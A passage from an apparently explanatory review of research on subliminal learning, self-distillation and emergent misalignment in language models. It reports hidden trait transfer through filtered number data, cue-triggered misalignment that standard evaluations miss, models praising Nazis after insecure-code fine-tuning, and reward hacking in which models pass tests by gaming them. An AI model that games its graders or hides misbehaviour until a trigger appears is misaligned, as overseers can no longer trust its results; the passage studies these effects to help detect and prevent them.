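Held-out loss doesn't help much more. When Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 sequences for 40 epochs, accuracy on held-out sequences stopped improving within a few epochs, but the preference for cats kept rising. Yanagisawa and colleagues stopped training when validation loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first epoch, and the students still acquired the trait. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, choosing the learning rate with the lowest held-out loss avoided most of the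 transfer for owls and dogs, but not for cats and dolphins.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, longer training made students worse at predicting ordinary text, and matched controls deteriorated about as much without acquiring the preference. The preference also passed from teacher to student in on-policy distillation. The control's teacher in that experiment had trained on documents without animals, so both students had something to learn, and we would expect KL to the teacher to fall in both runs.

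### Distillation of a steering vector

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. They claim that "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself.

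The teacher's vector is the average difference in the model's activations on number prompts between the cat prompt and a neutral one. The student's vector is the average difference in activations between the student and the starting model, both under the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. For controls trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity to the teacher's vector stayed near 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

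They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the cat prompt was still in place. Adding the vector to a teacher without a cat prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. In the student, resetting the activations along its learned direction to the starting model's values removed more than half of the preference. These tests are much stronger evidence than the similarity alone, but they leave part of the effect unexplained.

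The account explains how numbers can pass on a preference that nobody can see in them. The vector changes the model's answers about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. The filter removes any mention of animals but leaves the changed numbers. When the student learns the vector to predict those numbers, its answers about animals change too. The vector's effect on numbers differs between models, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. Qwen's vectors lowered Qwen's loss on numbers from its own teacher, while vectors from another model, OLMo, raised OLMo's loss on Qwen's numbers.

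Other results are harder to reconcile. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for four animals whose vectors had no steering effect on Qwen, including frogs and rabbits, did not transfer. But Feng and colleagues transferred the frog and rabbit preferences strongly at rank 1 after adjusting the learning rate. Tang and colleagues found that steerability predicted transfer, but not detectably once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students of prompted teachers differed internally from students of steered ones, and reported a failed attempt to train a steering vector on a prompted teacher's data.

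Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, independently of the prompt and neighbouring numbers. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models, so the order or context of the numbers matters more in OLMo-1B.

Blank and colleagues also thought that language models needed Adam or a similar optimiser for transfer, because a few very large gradients overwhelm the weak signal under plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, even when training all the weights. Feng and colleagues obtained it with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 sequences repeated for the same number of steps. Adam therefore makes transfer easier but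 is not necessary.

### Penalties that suppress the trait, and penalties that strengthen it

Regularisation restricts how a model can change in training, usually to prevent overfitting. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that it suppressed subliminal learning, while Feng and colleagues, who restricted something different, found that it strengthened the effect.

Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, adds a penalty for KL from the starting model to the fine-tuning loss:

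$$L=L_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{KL}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

The software computes the KL on the tokens of the teacher's replies. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three epochs, then falls steadily to zero. The tests used number sequences and worked solutions to GSM8K school math problems, all written by animal-loving teachers. The table shows averages over five models.

| Training | Change in animal probability, numbers | Change in animal probability, mathematics | Gain on GSM8K |
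|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | +0.03 points | −0.17 points | 25.2 points |
| Animal-loving teacher | +3.0 points | +3.32 points | 23.0 points |
| Animal-loving teacher, liminal training | +0.2 points | +0.85 points | 22.2 points |

On average, the penalty removed most of the trait and only slightly reduced the gain in mathematics, though Llama's gain fell by 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts or freezing some layers worked less consistently.

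The timing of the penalty mattered in a separate test, where the teacher's trait was visible in the data because the teacher wrote its solutions in French. Applying the penalty only in the first epoch held French answers to English questions at 7.3%, with GSM8K accuracy at 56.4%. Applying it only in the last epoch left 39.1% of answers in French and accuracy at 42.0%.

The animal and French figures are averages over the whole of training, so a method that merely delayed the trait would score well even if the finished student had acquired it. The published example curves do stay close to those of the control, but the rates at the end of training would be stronger evidence. In the MNIST experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training weakened the alignment between the two directions without stopping the student from acquiring the trait.

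Feng and colleagues instead restricted the weights, either by lowering the adapter's rank or by adding an L1 or L2 penalty, which shrinks the adapter's weights towards zero. Without a penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named the cat, but it did so 78% of the time with an L2 penalty and 80% with L1. The researchers regard more data as a third form of regularisation, because it makes each sequence harder to memorise. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference at every rank and also when all their weights were trainable.

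| | Yanagisawa and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | KL to the starting model on the teacher's replies | Adapter rank, size of the weights, amount of data |
| Number sequences | 7,500 | 10,000 to 500,000 in the main tests |
| Other data | 1,024 mathematics solutions | Filtered answers to ordinary instructions, preference pairs |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 throughout | Whichever gave the most transfer in each setting |
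| Effect on the trait | Weaker | Stronger |

The KL penalty works directly against the shift in number probabilities that carries the trait. Suppose the teacher gives a number a probability of 3% and the starting model gives it 1%. With λ at 1 and the method's temperature scaling left out, the student's total loss is lowest at 2%. A weight penalty lets the student reach 3% if it can do so with a small or simple change. A single vector that makes thousands of sequences slightly more likely is a simpler change than memorising each one. In the rank-128 student, the L2 penalty cut the effective number of directions in the update from 36.6 to 1.4, which fits this explanation.

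Learning rate could also explain some of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had earlier used one learning rate for every rank and found the most transfer at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues reproduced that pattern, then found that it disappeared when they used the best rate for each rank. At the shared rate, models trained at the lowest ranks had barely moved towards the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 with and without their penalty, so their results don't show whether the trait would return at a higher rate.

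The findings conflict most directly over KL. Feng and colleagues also trained students on preference pairs with DPO, in which the constant β sets the strength of an implied KL penalty. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the share of stories containing owls, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of that increase. Because β also changes how the loss treats each pair, this result doesn't isolate the effect of KL. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of penalty to the same number sequences, with the learning rate tuned for each. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a control that acts only on the direction associated with the trait, which requires knowing the trait in advance.

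### Finding the trait in the data or the student

People can't tell the teacher's preferred animal by reading the numbers, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models can't either. Hu and colleagues instead search for a system prompt that would explain the data, because in theory the prompt that produced the teacher's replies gives a lower expected loss on them than any other prompt.

The SALVE method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a soft prompt, 128 adjustable vectors that take the place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text. Because the model often gives a generic reply, SALVE generates many candidate sentences, keeps those that most reduce the loss on the data, and extends them sentence by sentence. On the number sequences from Qwen teachers, SALVE produced a prompt that named the teacher's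 preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method of the same kind, did so in 7 of 20. Five standard methods and two variants that favour readable text never did.

SALVE also identified the animal from data that had hardly changed the student. Llama students showed almost no preference after the usual training, but Hu and colleagues could produce one from the same data by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or by training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token on input. Data that leave one student without the trait may therefore still pass it to another. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE generally began to identify the animal at about the concentration where students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

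A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's preference could see a small effect and miss a larger one on a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers for each teacher. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher favoured. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering green more than that of answering emerald.

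Whether a preference shows can also depend on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved owls named the owl as their favourite 9% of the time. Students of teachers that hated owls never did, but they still gave the word a higher probability than the starting model did. Measuring probabilities can therefore reveal a change that doesn't show in sampled answers. Comparing activations before and after training can also reveal such a change.

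The probabilities a student assigns to animals also drift when its teacher has no trait to pass on. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that these probabilities fluctuated most for animals the starting model already favoured when students trained on an ordinary teacher's data, with a correlation of 0.87 for number sequences and 0.83 for mathematics solutions. They recommend comparing each student with its control throughout training, because some preferences appear and fade before the final checkpoint.

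## Teachers that have seen the answer

In the number experiments, a system prompt gave the teacher a preference that its student lacked. On-policy self-distillation instead gives the teacher more useful information, such as the solution to the problem the student is working on. The teacher and student are otherwise the same model, so developers don't need a stronger model as the teacher. Training lowers the KL between the two, which can happen because the student gets better at solving problems or because it starts to write like a model that already has the solution.

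### One model in two roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes the version for mathematics that several later studies test. A training step has three parts:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt.
2. The software builds a longer prompt from the same problem and a reference solution (the privileged context), and places the student's attempt after it. The model with this prompt is the teacher. It writes nothing, but gives every possible next token a probability at each point in the attempt.
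3. The software compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.

After training, the student works from the problem alone. If x is the problem, c the privileged context and y the student's attempt, training minimises

$$L=\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where D is KL in either direction or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each model from the midpoint between them.

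The method is appealing because it provides feedback where reinforcement learning has none. In *TISD* (2026), Qwen3-8B made eight attempts at each of 32 programming problems. All eight failed on 19 of the problems, so GRPO would have had nothing to learn from them. A teacher with privileged context can still score every token of a failed attempt.

The standard teacher prompt, which *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to reason independently, to backtrack if something doesn't work, and not to copy or paraphrase the reference solution. But a model with the solution in its prompt has little reason to backtrack.

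Suppose that at five points in an attempt, the student gives the word "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.02. Reverse KL is 0.58 nats at each point. The attempt also contains a digit that depends on something the student doesn't know. The teacher gives the correct digit 0.99, while the student gives all ten digits 0.1 each, which adds 3.82 nats and brings the total to 6.70. If the student now lowers its probability of "Wait" to 0.02, the total falls by 43%, to 3.82, although the student is no more likely to write the correct digit and may be less likely to find its own mistakes.

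### Fewer doubts and shorter answers

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can shorten a model's reasoning and lower its performance in mathematics. They attribute the decline to the loss of phrases that express uncertainty. Richer information in the teacher's prompt suppressed these phrases more.

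Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO, another form of self-distillation, on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave some SDPO teachers a full solution and others a solution without its thinking section. According to TechTalks' *The paradox of LLM self-distillation* (2026), the results depended on the number of training problems. With 1 to 128 problems, SDPO reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter than GRPO's. With hundreds or thousands of problems, GRPO kept improving on unfamiliar problems, while SDPO's scores on evaluation benchmarks fell sharply. A developer who saw only the training score and response length in the small runs would have thought SDPO was the better method.

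*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the role of uncertainty more directly by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own reasoning traces. The traces all had correct answers, but they were generated in a way that suppressed expressions of uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. That is only two questions, but the other models' scores also fell, some by more than half.

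### Thinking models that got worse

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that write long reasoning before they answer. They gave the teacher full solutions to 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested the students on three competitions of 30 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
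|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

A control shows that the solution caused much of the harm. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B without a solution in the teacher's prompt, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger teacher had the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%. Training minimised the same divergence both times, so a developer could not have told from a falling divergence curve which student was improving.

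The harm appeared only when the token limit allowed long reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled models did about as well as before or better. At 32,000 tokens or more, they matched their old scores at best, and their responses were much shorter. Training had capped attempts at 4,096 tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the student that improved had trained under the same cap.

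Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of the solution by having two teachers score the same attempts, one with answer information and one without. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave low scores to the words "But wait". In another, which ended correctly, it gave one "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Teachers without the solution tended to score such words favorably.

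The trained students showed the same pattern. Qwen3-1.7B originally wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. Training with the uninformed larger teacher left the rate at 3.79, and training with the informed one cut it to 2.54. The changes were smaller across the five self-distilled models. Checking words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29. That 2.5% drop seems too small to explain the lost accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

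They suspect a broader loss of what they call forks, points where several continuations are plausible. With a full solution in the prompt, the median share of such points in Qwen3-4B's reasoning fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. The informed model's answers were much shorter than usual, yet it still got at least one of several attempts right about as often as before, or more often. The student learned to give short answers too, but it lacked the solution that made them work for the informed model.

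### Where the KL concentrates

If much of the KL comes from style rather than substance, this should be visible in individual tokens. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the token in each programming attempt where student and teacher disagreed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token had nothing to do with the code's logic and was instead part of something like a comment or a docstring (a note on what a function does). By the study's assessment, the token with the most disagreement was the main cause of failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

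*TISD* reports a similar analysis for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On average, that one token accounted for 9% to 20% of the KL of a whole failed response. Replacing it with the teacher's choice while leaving the rest of the program unchanged fixed at most 1.7% of failures.

Using the teacher's token at the point of largest disagreement could still help. When Qwen3-8B rewrote everything after the teacher's token, it solved 18 of 181 previously failed attempts, compared with three when it kept its original token and rewrote the rest. The two smaller models benefited little or not at all.

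One of the problems was to count triples of letters at evenly spaced positions i, j and k. The student wrote "this means j", defined j as the midpoint of i and k, and looped over i and k, overlooking that the midpoint might not be a whole number. The teacher preferred "k" to "j". When the student continued from "this means k", it looped over i and j instead, and the program worked. Changing one variable name led to a different algorithm. *TISD* also counts the reasoning before the program as non-code text, so the high share of disagreements outside the code probably overstates how many were trivial.

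*Self-Distilled Reasoner* found a similar imbalance in mathematics, where connecting words in the reasoning had disproportionately large KL values. The method therefore limits how much any one token can contribute. Kaur and colleagues report that later updates remove the feedback on deliberation words entirely.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether the teacher's disagreements with the student help. They sampled many continuations from the branching points in a student's attempts and estimated how often each possible next token led to a correct answer. These estimates gave them the ideal direction for changing the student's probabilities. They compared it with the direction of the distillation update using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

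For Qwen3-1.7B on reading-comprehension questions, the mean similarity was 0.058 in attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 in those that ended in a right one. Some disagreements were only about wording, such as "four" instead of "4". The correlation between a token's KL and the usefulness of the update was positive but below 0.05. A high KL is therefore a very poor guide to where the student has something to learn, yet high values get the most weight in the average KL.

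### A reference solution the student never saw

Sometimes a student's output shows that it has copied a teacher with privileged context. *TISD* reproduces a response to a multiple-choice question about a protein's stability. The student wrote that its approach "aligns with the reference solution's framework and methodology", although its prompt contained no solution. It repeated this claim several times and chose an option without discussing the protein.

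The student had trained with TRD, a related method in which the informed teacher rewrites the student's attempts and the student trains on the rewrites. The response comes from a run that collapsed between steps 245 and 320, when validation accuracy fell from 64.8% to zero and the student's average response grew from 282 tokens to the limit of 8,192. The response is therefore an extreme example, but it shows how a phrase that makes sense for the teacher can become meaningless when the student uses it.

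Developers can prevent much of this by checking the training text. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, gives the model privileged notes while it generates its own training data. Without safeguards, all the outputs referred to the notes. With five of six prompting strategies, the true rate of such references was between 0% and 2%. *GATES* (2026) discards questions that mention the teacher's document and teacher answers that refer to it. Leakage also does not always grow with training. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the share of student responses that leaked privileged information on the TauBench benchmark did not increase.

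### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

A teacher's incidental habits can pass to a student even without privileged context. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often its student later responded in Spanish. That rate depended on the direction of the KL divergence and on which model generated the training text.

| | Student writes the text | Teacher writes the text |
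|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Almost entirely Spanish | Almost entirely Spanish |
| Reverse KL | Mostly English | Almost entirely Spanish |

The proposed explanation is that once the student has begun in English, the teacher also gives English a high probability, despite its instruction. Suppose that at the first word, the teacher gives Spanish a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. Under forward KL, the update on a token is the difference between the two probabilities, here about 0.9 towards Spanish. Under reverse KL, the update is scaled by the student's own probability and is only about 0.009. The push towards Spanish is roughly a hundred times weaker, so the student goes on writing English.

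In this example, reverse KL at the first word is 2.3 nats. If the two models agree from then on, the average over a 100-token response is 0.023 nats per token. A student that had switched to Spanish and matched its teacher throughout would have a KL of zero. On a typical plot, 0.023 and zero would be hard to tell apart, though one student writes in English and the other in Spanish.

The loss can also miss a change in when a student uses tools. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (July 2026) studies this problem, called tool-call drift, in distillation from several teachers. One teacher scores examples that need a tool call, and another scores examples that need an ordinary reply. The software receives only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, rescales each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to 1, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

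Suppose the correct action is to reply, but the student gives a 20% probability to the token that opens a tool call. If that token isn't among the teacher's top 32, the comparison leaves it out. As long as the student's probabilities for those 32 tokens are in the same proportions as the teacher's, the loss at this point is exactly zero, yet the student would make an unwanted tool call one time in five. The software discards the relevant probability before it takes any average, so averaging doesn't cause this problem.

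### A plateau that revealed missing facts

KL to the teacher can also be a reliable warning. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built a task that separates facts from the skill of combining them. Each fact was a random table mapping two digits to a third, so a model could only memorise it.

Tang and Yang taught a student 20 tables and how to apply them one after another in a chain. One teacher also knew five more tables. The other knew no extra tables but could do branching calculations, which require working out two parts separately and then combining them. Both teachers came from the same starting model as the student and used no privileged context. They then distilled each teacher into a copy of the student, using text the student wrote and reverse KL as the loss.

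With the teacher of branching calculations, KL fell towards zero, and more than 95% of the student's training attempts were correct by the end. With the teacher that knew more tables, KL levelled off above zero, and at most about 30% of attempts were correct. The remaining KL was concentrated at the digits that depended on the new tables. The teacher was confident at those digits, while the student still spread its probability over several options because it lacked the facts, so the plateau was an accurate sign of what the student didn't know.

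Tests after training confirmed this. Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they had not seen before. Students of the knowledgeable teacher correctly answered 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of chains made up only of such questions.

Reverse KL measured the gap but did little to close it, for the same reason it didn't push the student towards Spanish. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B.

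Tang and Yang also tested real facts from 2026. The teacher's accuracy on these was 84.6%, but the student's fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after distillation with reverse KL. They cite another team that taught a model facts by self-distillation, with the information in the teacher's prompt, so the limitation may not apply to every setup.

Tang and Yang could easily interpret the KL plateau because they knew exactly what each teacher had learned and could see which tokens accounted for the remaining KL. A developer with only the average curve couldn't tell whether the plateau came from missing facts, a learning rate that was too low, or a student that was too small. In self-distillation, some KL may also remain because the student can't infer everything in the teacher's prompt.

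### When self-distillation helps

The clearest gains in these studies are in programming. *TISD* used coding problems to compare SDPO with GRPO on three models. The SDPO teacher received one of the student's successful attempts if there was one, and otherwise feedback such as error messages. The average score rose from 29.4% to 49.2% with SDPO and to 41.4% with GRPO. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* suggests that the benefit comes less from correcting individual errors than from steering what the student writes next. This would explain how a KL concentrated on comments can still produce better programs.

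It also helps if the feedback follows the student's own reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher received a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt. The student scored 5.27 points higher than when the teacher received a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. A reference solution usually takes a different route, so it changes the teacher's predictions even where the student was right. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* explains that when the teacher receives a description of a bug instead, the feedback concentrates around the faulty line.

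Shorter answers can be a legitimate aim. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an instruction to be concise instead of a solution. They report that their method substantially shortened the reasoning on easy problems while preserving the deliberation that hard ones need. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that received only the final answer did less damage than one with the full solution. Switching off thinking during training left Qwen3-4B's average almost unchanged, going from 59.1% to 59.0%. Models that don't write long reasoning improved by 0.6 points on an arithmetic game.

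The solution may contribute little to such gains. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compared students whose teacher had a clean solution with students whose teacher was the same model without one. After 100 steps, the students whose teacher had the solution scored 1.30 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 2.41. On 90 problems outside the training domain, the difference after 50 steps was 0.83 points, and the interval included zero. A developer who compares a self-distilled student only with the untrained model could easily credit the solution with gains the teacher would have produced without it.

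A good average score can also hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Ideal reinforcement learning keeps a model's correct methods in their original proportions. In self-distillation, a correct attempt sampled for the teacher's prompt will usually use the most common method, which makes the teacher even more likely to use that method. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found this pattern in a path-finding task and in science questions. The self-distilled models had competitive average scores, but their answers were much less varied than those of models trained by reinforcement learning, and they failed on unfamiliar problems that required several different strategies.

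## Insecure code, gamed tests and how far a bad habit spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change its answers on subjects that the training data never mention. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned chat models on programming requests answered with insecure code, which the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Their score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, also fell to 47.4%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

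Loss on the code doesn't measure how the model responds in conversations on other subjects, but it could still be a useful warning if it differed between runs where the harm spreads and runs where it doesn't.

### One set of answers, two lessons

Betley and colleagues trained two sets of control models. One set learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. They argue that a legitimate reason accounts for the bad code, so the model doesn't have to become malicious to predict it.

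A search found no published comparison of the losses in the insecure and educational runs, but the definition of loss suggests how they might differ. Suppose a single token makes a 200-token answer insecure, and before fine-tuning, the model gives that token a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.6 after a request for insecure code. The loss on that token is then 3.00 nats and 0.51 nats respectively, so the average over the answer differs by about 0.012 nats. If both models end up giving the token a probability of 0.95, their final losses would be the same, although only one model had become malicious.

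Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, argue that the initial difference matters because less surprising data put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They add a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in two separate runs on the same answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a different system prompt in each run. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

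The same method worked on insecure code. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model in the prompt that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt with no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained on the educational data, and concluded that the teaching context works as a kind of inoculation.

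In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach these weights while the model learns its task, and remove them afterwards. Attaching them lowers the initial loss on the task, which fits the idea that the added weights already partly account for the trait. But a low starting loss isn't a reliable sign of safety, because a prompt that correctly named the programming language would presumably lower the loss too, without affecting what the model learned about harming users.

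Reading the training data doesn't always reveal the danger either. Tan and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune. Harmless answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Training on the educational control data can still cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

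Mixing bad data with good can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They then asked the models the standard questions with and without a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings.

| Model | Insecure share of the data | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the Python prompt |
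|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed all four models. The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A separate evaluation can therefore have the same gaps in coverage as a loss curve.

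In one set of experiments, loss helped predict hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculating system prompt. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its replies were misaligned once the researchers restored the training prompt. When it learned from answers by Qwen3-32B, the figure was 21.6%. In a wider comparison using two other models, misalignment under cues like the training prompt increased with the loss on the training data. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' account, but the comparison holds the task and the kind of harm fixed, so it doesn't provide a loss above which any dataset becomes dangerous.

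### Why the narrow lesson is hard to learn

If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the model can fit the data by giving harmful advice about medicine or by giving harmful advice about everything. The training loss doesn't penalise the broader solution because the data contain no questions on other subjects. To learn the narrower solution, the model also has to learn to limit the harmful advice to medicine, and the data contain no evidence of that limit.

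Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) supplied that evidence with a KL penalty that discourages changes to the model's answers on other topics:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{harmful data}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}^{\text{other topics}}$$

The penalty makes it possible to compare a narrow solution with the general one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, saying that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights, measured by the parameter norm. It is stable if small disturbances to the weights don't raise the loss much.

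An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty changes which solution training prefers.

| Solution | Loss on the harmful data | KL on other topics | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice on every subject | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Harmful advice on medicine only | 1.25 | 0.01 | 1.26 |

With the penalty, the narrow solution has a clearly lower loss. Without it, the general solution has the lower loss, by 0.05 nats. If the developer removes the penalty and continues training, the model can therefore reduce its loss by becoming harmful on every subject. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that the penalty suppresses the spread, but that misalignment generalises after minimal training without it.

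The KL penalty also has a drawback when developers want a lesson to generalise, as they usually do. *In-Training Defenses* found that the penalty significantly impeded learning of harmless tasks that differed from what the model already tended to do. Riché and colleagues tested it on nine datasets that each combined a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. The penalty performed worst overall of the four existing methods they compared, even though they chose its best strength separately for each dataset.

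The run with the lowest loss can also be the most misaligned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful datasets, including risky financial advice. In most cases, broad misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. They then varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a run with both lower loss and better behaviour than another. The largest such advantage shrank as they tested more answers, which suggests that it was mostly sampling noise.

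Those results don't show that a low loss itself causes misalignment, because longer or more intense training could produce both. Misalignment can also follow from training on data that nobody would call malicious. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange network. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning may therefore cause misalignment by weakening earlier safety training as well as by teaching a harmful lesson.

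A model can also learn a bad habit well without becoming much more misaligned in general. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and an equal number of ordinary examples. On 150 new tasks that could be gamed, the model scored 63.5 out of 100 for reward hacking, compared with 20.9 before training. But only 0.8% to 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.45% before training. Tan and colleagues did find broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on demonstrations from the same source. Either the difference in models or the benign half of the Qwen data could have limited the spread. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, the low rate on general questions also doesn't rule out more misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data.

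### Passing the tests without solving the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model may find bad behaviour itself, without anyone writing harmful examples. In programming, the grader usually runs a set of tests, and the model may exploit any weaknesses in them. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers: one passes by solving the problem, one passes by gaming the tests and six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so both passing answers receive the same advantage, 1.73. The algorithm makes each of them more likely, and both raise the reward curve by the same amount.

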